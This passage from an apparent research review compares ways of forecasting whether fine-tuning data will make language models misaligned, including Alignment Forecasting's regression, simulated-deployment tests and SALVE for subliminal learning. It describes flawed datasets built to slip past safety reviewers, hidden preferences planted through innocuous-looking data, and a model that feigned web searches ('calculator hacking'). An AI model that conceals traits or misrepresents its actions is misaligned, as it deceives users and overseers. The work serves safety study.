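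(0.8/0.7)⁸ × (0.2/0.3)² ≈ 1.3.

The rival forecast's success doesn't show that the explanation is false. Bad medical advice may well strengthen a malicious character inside the model, even if a reader can also see that the advice is bad. But a mechanistic forecast strongly supports the explanation only if it is right where rival forecasts are wrong.

### Forecasting by reading the data

For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy, deception or hallucination. The questions cover 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 failure modes.

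Every dataset has about 1,000 examples. Ten of the datasets contain one kind of flaw in one subject, such as medical answers with invented statistics. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that had the flaw but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six contain sound answers to factual questions. The remaining sixteen are versions of two real collections, Dolci and UltraChat. In most of these, the researchers replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the examples with flawed ones.

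To measure each failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad option each. In one, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option praises the idea. The model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times afterwards. A failure has "emerged" if the rate of bad answers passes two tests. The rise must be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and it must exceed

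μ + *K*σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that harmless datasets cause in the same model. The researchers set *K* for each model so that at most 5 per cent of results from other harmless datasets would pass. For example, if harmless training raises sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, σ is 1 point and *K* is 2, the rise must exceed 2.5 points.

Their forecaster combines four signals.

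| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α | how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| γ | how coherently the data pushes towards this failure | −0.50 |
| *B* | the dataset's highest γ for any failure | +2.40 |
| *b* | how often the model chooses the bad option before training | −0.19 |

To obtain γ, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on the dataset, and another language model scores the report and some of the examples for each failure. A logistic regression then gives

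log-odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*,

with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. If γ and *B* are both one standard deviation higher, it is 48 per cent. The negative weight on γ doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. The two signals are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.97, and the regression uses γ to make a small correction to *B*.

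Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets that they had also kept out of the fitting. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22 per cent).

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals combined | 0.801 |
| Language models shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
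| α alone | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The combined forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. Someone who always forecast 22 per cent would score

0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.172,

so the method reduces the error by a little over a fifth. Nobody would know the rate of 22 per cent in advance, but the rate of 25 per cent in the training cases would have served almost as well. The improvement is real but much less striking than the comparison with the frontier models, all of which did worse than α alone.

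Reading the data helps. In a version fitted only to the training cases, removing both γ and *B* cut the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.736. The drop was larger, from 0.792 to 0.700, when ranking cases that involve the same failure. A developer choosing between datasets faces this kind of ranking, and α can't help with it because it is the same for every dataset.

The forecaster is much weaker at predicting which models a dataset will damage. Only *b* depends on the target model, and it adds little. Mechanistic methods could help here. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, for instance, insecure code reliably misaligned only very large models, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the code.

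### Limits of the labels

The 426 cases come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. Chen and colleagues give a standard-error range of 0.774 to 0.827 for the AUROC, but they calculated it as if the cases were independent, so it is probably too narrow. Across 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The cases labelled as failures also include direct learning, such as a model becoming more sycophantic after training on sycophantic business advice, which is less surprising than broad misalignment.

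The multiple-choice results also may not carry over to conversation. The researchers used their signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, then trained GPT-4.1 on the rest. Another model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version, and a judge scored how concerning the behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two averages are too close to show whether filtering helped.

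Filtering reduced bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but for GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of examples at random reduced them more. These experiments test using the signals to filter examples, not the accuracy of the forecasts. Still, they give little reason to assume that a forecast about multiple-choice answers also predicts harm to users.

### Theory without activations

The forecaster uses no activations, but its design draws on theory. Chen and colleagues introduced *B* because earlier work, including the OpenAI study that found the toxic persona feature, suggested that a broad misaligned persona drives emergent misalignment. If one persona causes many failures, a dataset's strongest push towards any one of them should help to predict the others.

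Removing *B* alone slightly improved the AUROC, to 0.809, but γ also draws on the persona idea, since the scoring model has to judge whether the data would teach a trait that the target model would adopt or only scattered noise. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the idea is unnecessary. A better test would compare two readers with the same base rates and examples, only one of whom is told to look for a persona. If that reader did better, research on internal features would have improved a forecast that doesn't measure any features. Mechanistic research would deserve only part of the credit, because Betley and colleagues had already found by testing behaviour alone that the damage is broad.

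### Text embeddings and past averages

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* comes closer to a direct comparison because it uses activations, gradients and text embeddings to predict the same changes in values. For the embeddings, the researchers took example answers that express each value and measured how much the training data pointed in the same direction.

Overall, embeddings did better for ordinary fine-tuning, and activations did better for preference training. Embeddings worked surprisingly well on broad datasets, perhaps because the meaning of playful or cautious answers already indicates which values they will teach. Activations did better on the buggy code, where the embeddings captured only harmless programming requests. But that result comes from only one dataset, and the embeddings were a weak baseline, since a language model asked to review the code might have found the bugs.

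*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tests ways to predict how steering a model towards one behaviour will change others. The similarity between written descriptions of two behaviours barely predicted these side effects, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. A forecaster based on the model's internals correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases where it expected the largest effects, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always predicting the more common direction. But the forecaster was worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple ranking of behaviours by how much they had changed, on average, when researchers steered towards other things.

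### Running the new model on old conversations

The obvious alternative to a mechanistic forecast is to run the trained model and count its failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

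For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For disallowed content, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

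Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so assuming that nothing would change could also give a high correlation. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their method would be more accurate than this assumption for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate for 8.

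Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. But they also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, and found that the simulation would have revealed it before release. A purely behavioural method can therefore find a new kind of failure, as well as estimate the rates of known ones.

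The method can't predict the effect of a dataset before training, and it is poorly suited to rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. An explanation that identified the circumstances of such a failure would let researchers test those circumstances directly. Mechanistic forecasts are therefore more valuable for rare failures than for common ones, which a developer can count.

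### Data that looks harmless

Reading the training data should fail to predict what a model will learn when the text contains no sign of it. Mengru Wang and colleagues give examples in their work on Manipulating Data Features. Their datasets about pandas, Ronald Reagan and other targets had passed checks by people and language models. A keyword search and GPT-4o, both weak baselines, also found no bias in any of them. Training on some of them still changed the model's preferences, and injecting their average activations gave some warning of this.

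Internal methods could prove useful on such data because the information may lie in how the data relates to the model. Suppose a model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers. The instruction makes some numbers slightly more likely. A reader sees only numbers, but another copy of the model can calculate how probable each list is with and without the instruction.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, turned this into a method called SALVE. It searches for the instruction *s* that makes the data most probable, by minimising

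*L*(*s*) = the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*),

where *x* is a request, *y* is the answer in the dataset and *p* comes from the untrained model. With unlimited data, the original instruction gives the lowest possible value, because *L*(*s*) equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the answers under the original instruction and those under *s*. In practice nobody can try every instruction. SALVE first uses the model's gradients to find a string of 128 artificial tokens that minimises *L*. It then asks the model to put this string into words, and builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest *L*.

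The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls.

| Instruction | Average *L* | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| None | 0.523 | – |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.4-mini saw examples of the data and the value of *L* for its earlier proposals, but it never named the animal. SALVE, which has access to the model's gradients, clearly did better than this method of reading the text. That isn't a success for a mechanistic explanation, because SALVE doesn't identify any feature or circuit that carries the preference.

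SALVE also doesn't yet reliably forecast what training will do. It often identified the animal in data from two Llama models whose preferences hardly changed after ordinary training on that data. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the model's instructions during training and testing, the preference appeared. The data contained the trait, but whether the model acquired it depended on the training method. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had created the preference through steering rather than an instruction.

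Gradients don't always work on this kind of data either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) used them to look for the number lists responsible for a model's preference for an animal. On Qwen2.5-3B, the best method separated influential lists from harmless ones clearly for dogs but much less well for elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole lists barely worked for animals other than dogs. The method also used a model that already had the preference, so it traced a known effect to its source rather than forecasting one.

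### A mechanism that beat its rivals

The best case for a mechanistic forecast on such data comes from a very small network. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy some of the teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. The student never sees a digit during training but can recognise digits afterwards. Madl's explanation is that copying these outputs pulls the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The forecast is therefore the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the teacher's overall weight change.

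Across 54 kinds of noise, this cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's later accuracy. The size of the first step, a simpler measure taken from the same gradient, had a correlation of −0.36 and would have misled a forecaster. Before training students on five new kinds of noise, Madl fixed predictions of their accuracy, which were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Madl's intuition was that one kind, noise containing only fine detail, would teach the student little. The mechanistic prediction, based on the cosine, was an accuracy of 81.5 per cent, and the student reached 82.5 per cent.

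The method did not carry over to language models. A preference for one word spread mainly through other words with similar output vectors, even when the researcher excluded the preferred word from training. The cosine doesn't measure this route. In one family of models, it still correlated with how much of the preference the student acquired. But changing the starting weights, which should have mattered if the mechanism were the same, did not stop the transfer. Madl therefore distinguishes a score that only predicts transfer from one that measures something transfer depends on. A developer would also need a threshold with a known rate of missed cases, and none of the scores tested on language models provides one. The cosine also requires the teacher's weights from before and after training, which a developer who receives only a dataset won't have.

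### What a fair comparison needs

No published study appears to compare an internal method with a good reader of the data at predicting emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues did not test Manipulating Data Features because it requires activations, which they could not obtain for proprietary models. They used *b*, the model's rate of bad answers before training, as the nearest substitute, and it had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself. That result is almost no evidence about Manipulating Data Features, since *b* doesn't depend on the dataset. However, four of their five test models have open weights, so a direct comparison is possible on those four.

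The two methods predict different things on different data, so their published scores can't be meaningfully compared. A fair comparison would use the same datasets and labels for both. Researchers could inject each dataset's average activations into the untrained model, give it the 200 multiple-choice questions, and use the rise in bad answers as the forecast.

The two forecasts would also need the same access to earlier outcomes. The regression learned its base rates and weights from 2,336 labelled cases, whereas the forecast in Manipulating Data Features had no such training. Researchers could use those cases to choose one rule for setting the injection strength, then apply it unchanged to the test models. They could then add the internal forecast to the regression as a fifth signal. If the Brier score on the test cases improved, the activations would contain useful information that the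 reader and the base rates did not provide.

The datasets should include visible flaws, hidden preferences and harmless controls that look similar. A reader would have most of the relevant information if the datasets contained only visible flaws, and almost no chance of forecasting correctly if they contained only hidden preferences. Pairs that look alike but have different effects, such as the two versions of each false fact in *Knowingly Wrong*, would be especially informative.

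Even if activations clearly gave better forecasts, the explanation might not have contributed anything. Zhang and colleagues used random directions to predict which questions a misaligned model would fail on, without naming any mechanism. A fair comparison should therefore include a version of the internal method that uses random directions, or features that are irrelevant according to the explanation. If a forecast from persona features did no better than that version, the result would support giving forecasters access to the model, but not the claim that a malicious character causes the failures.
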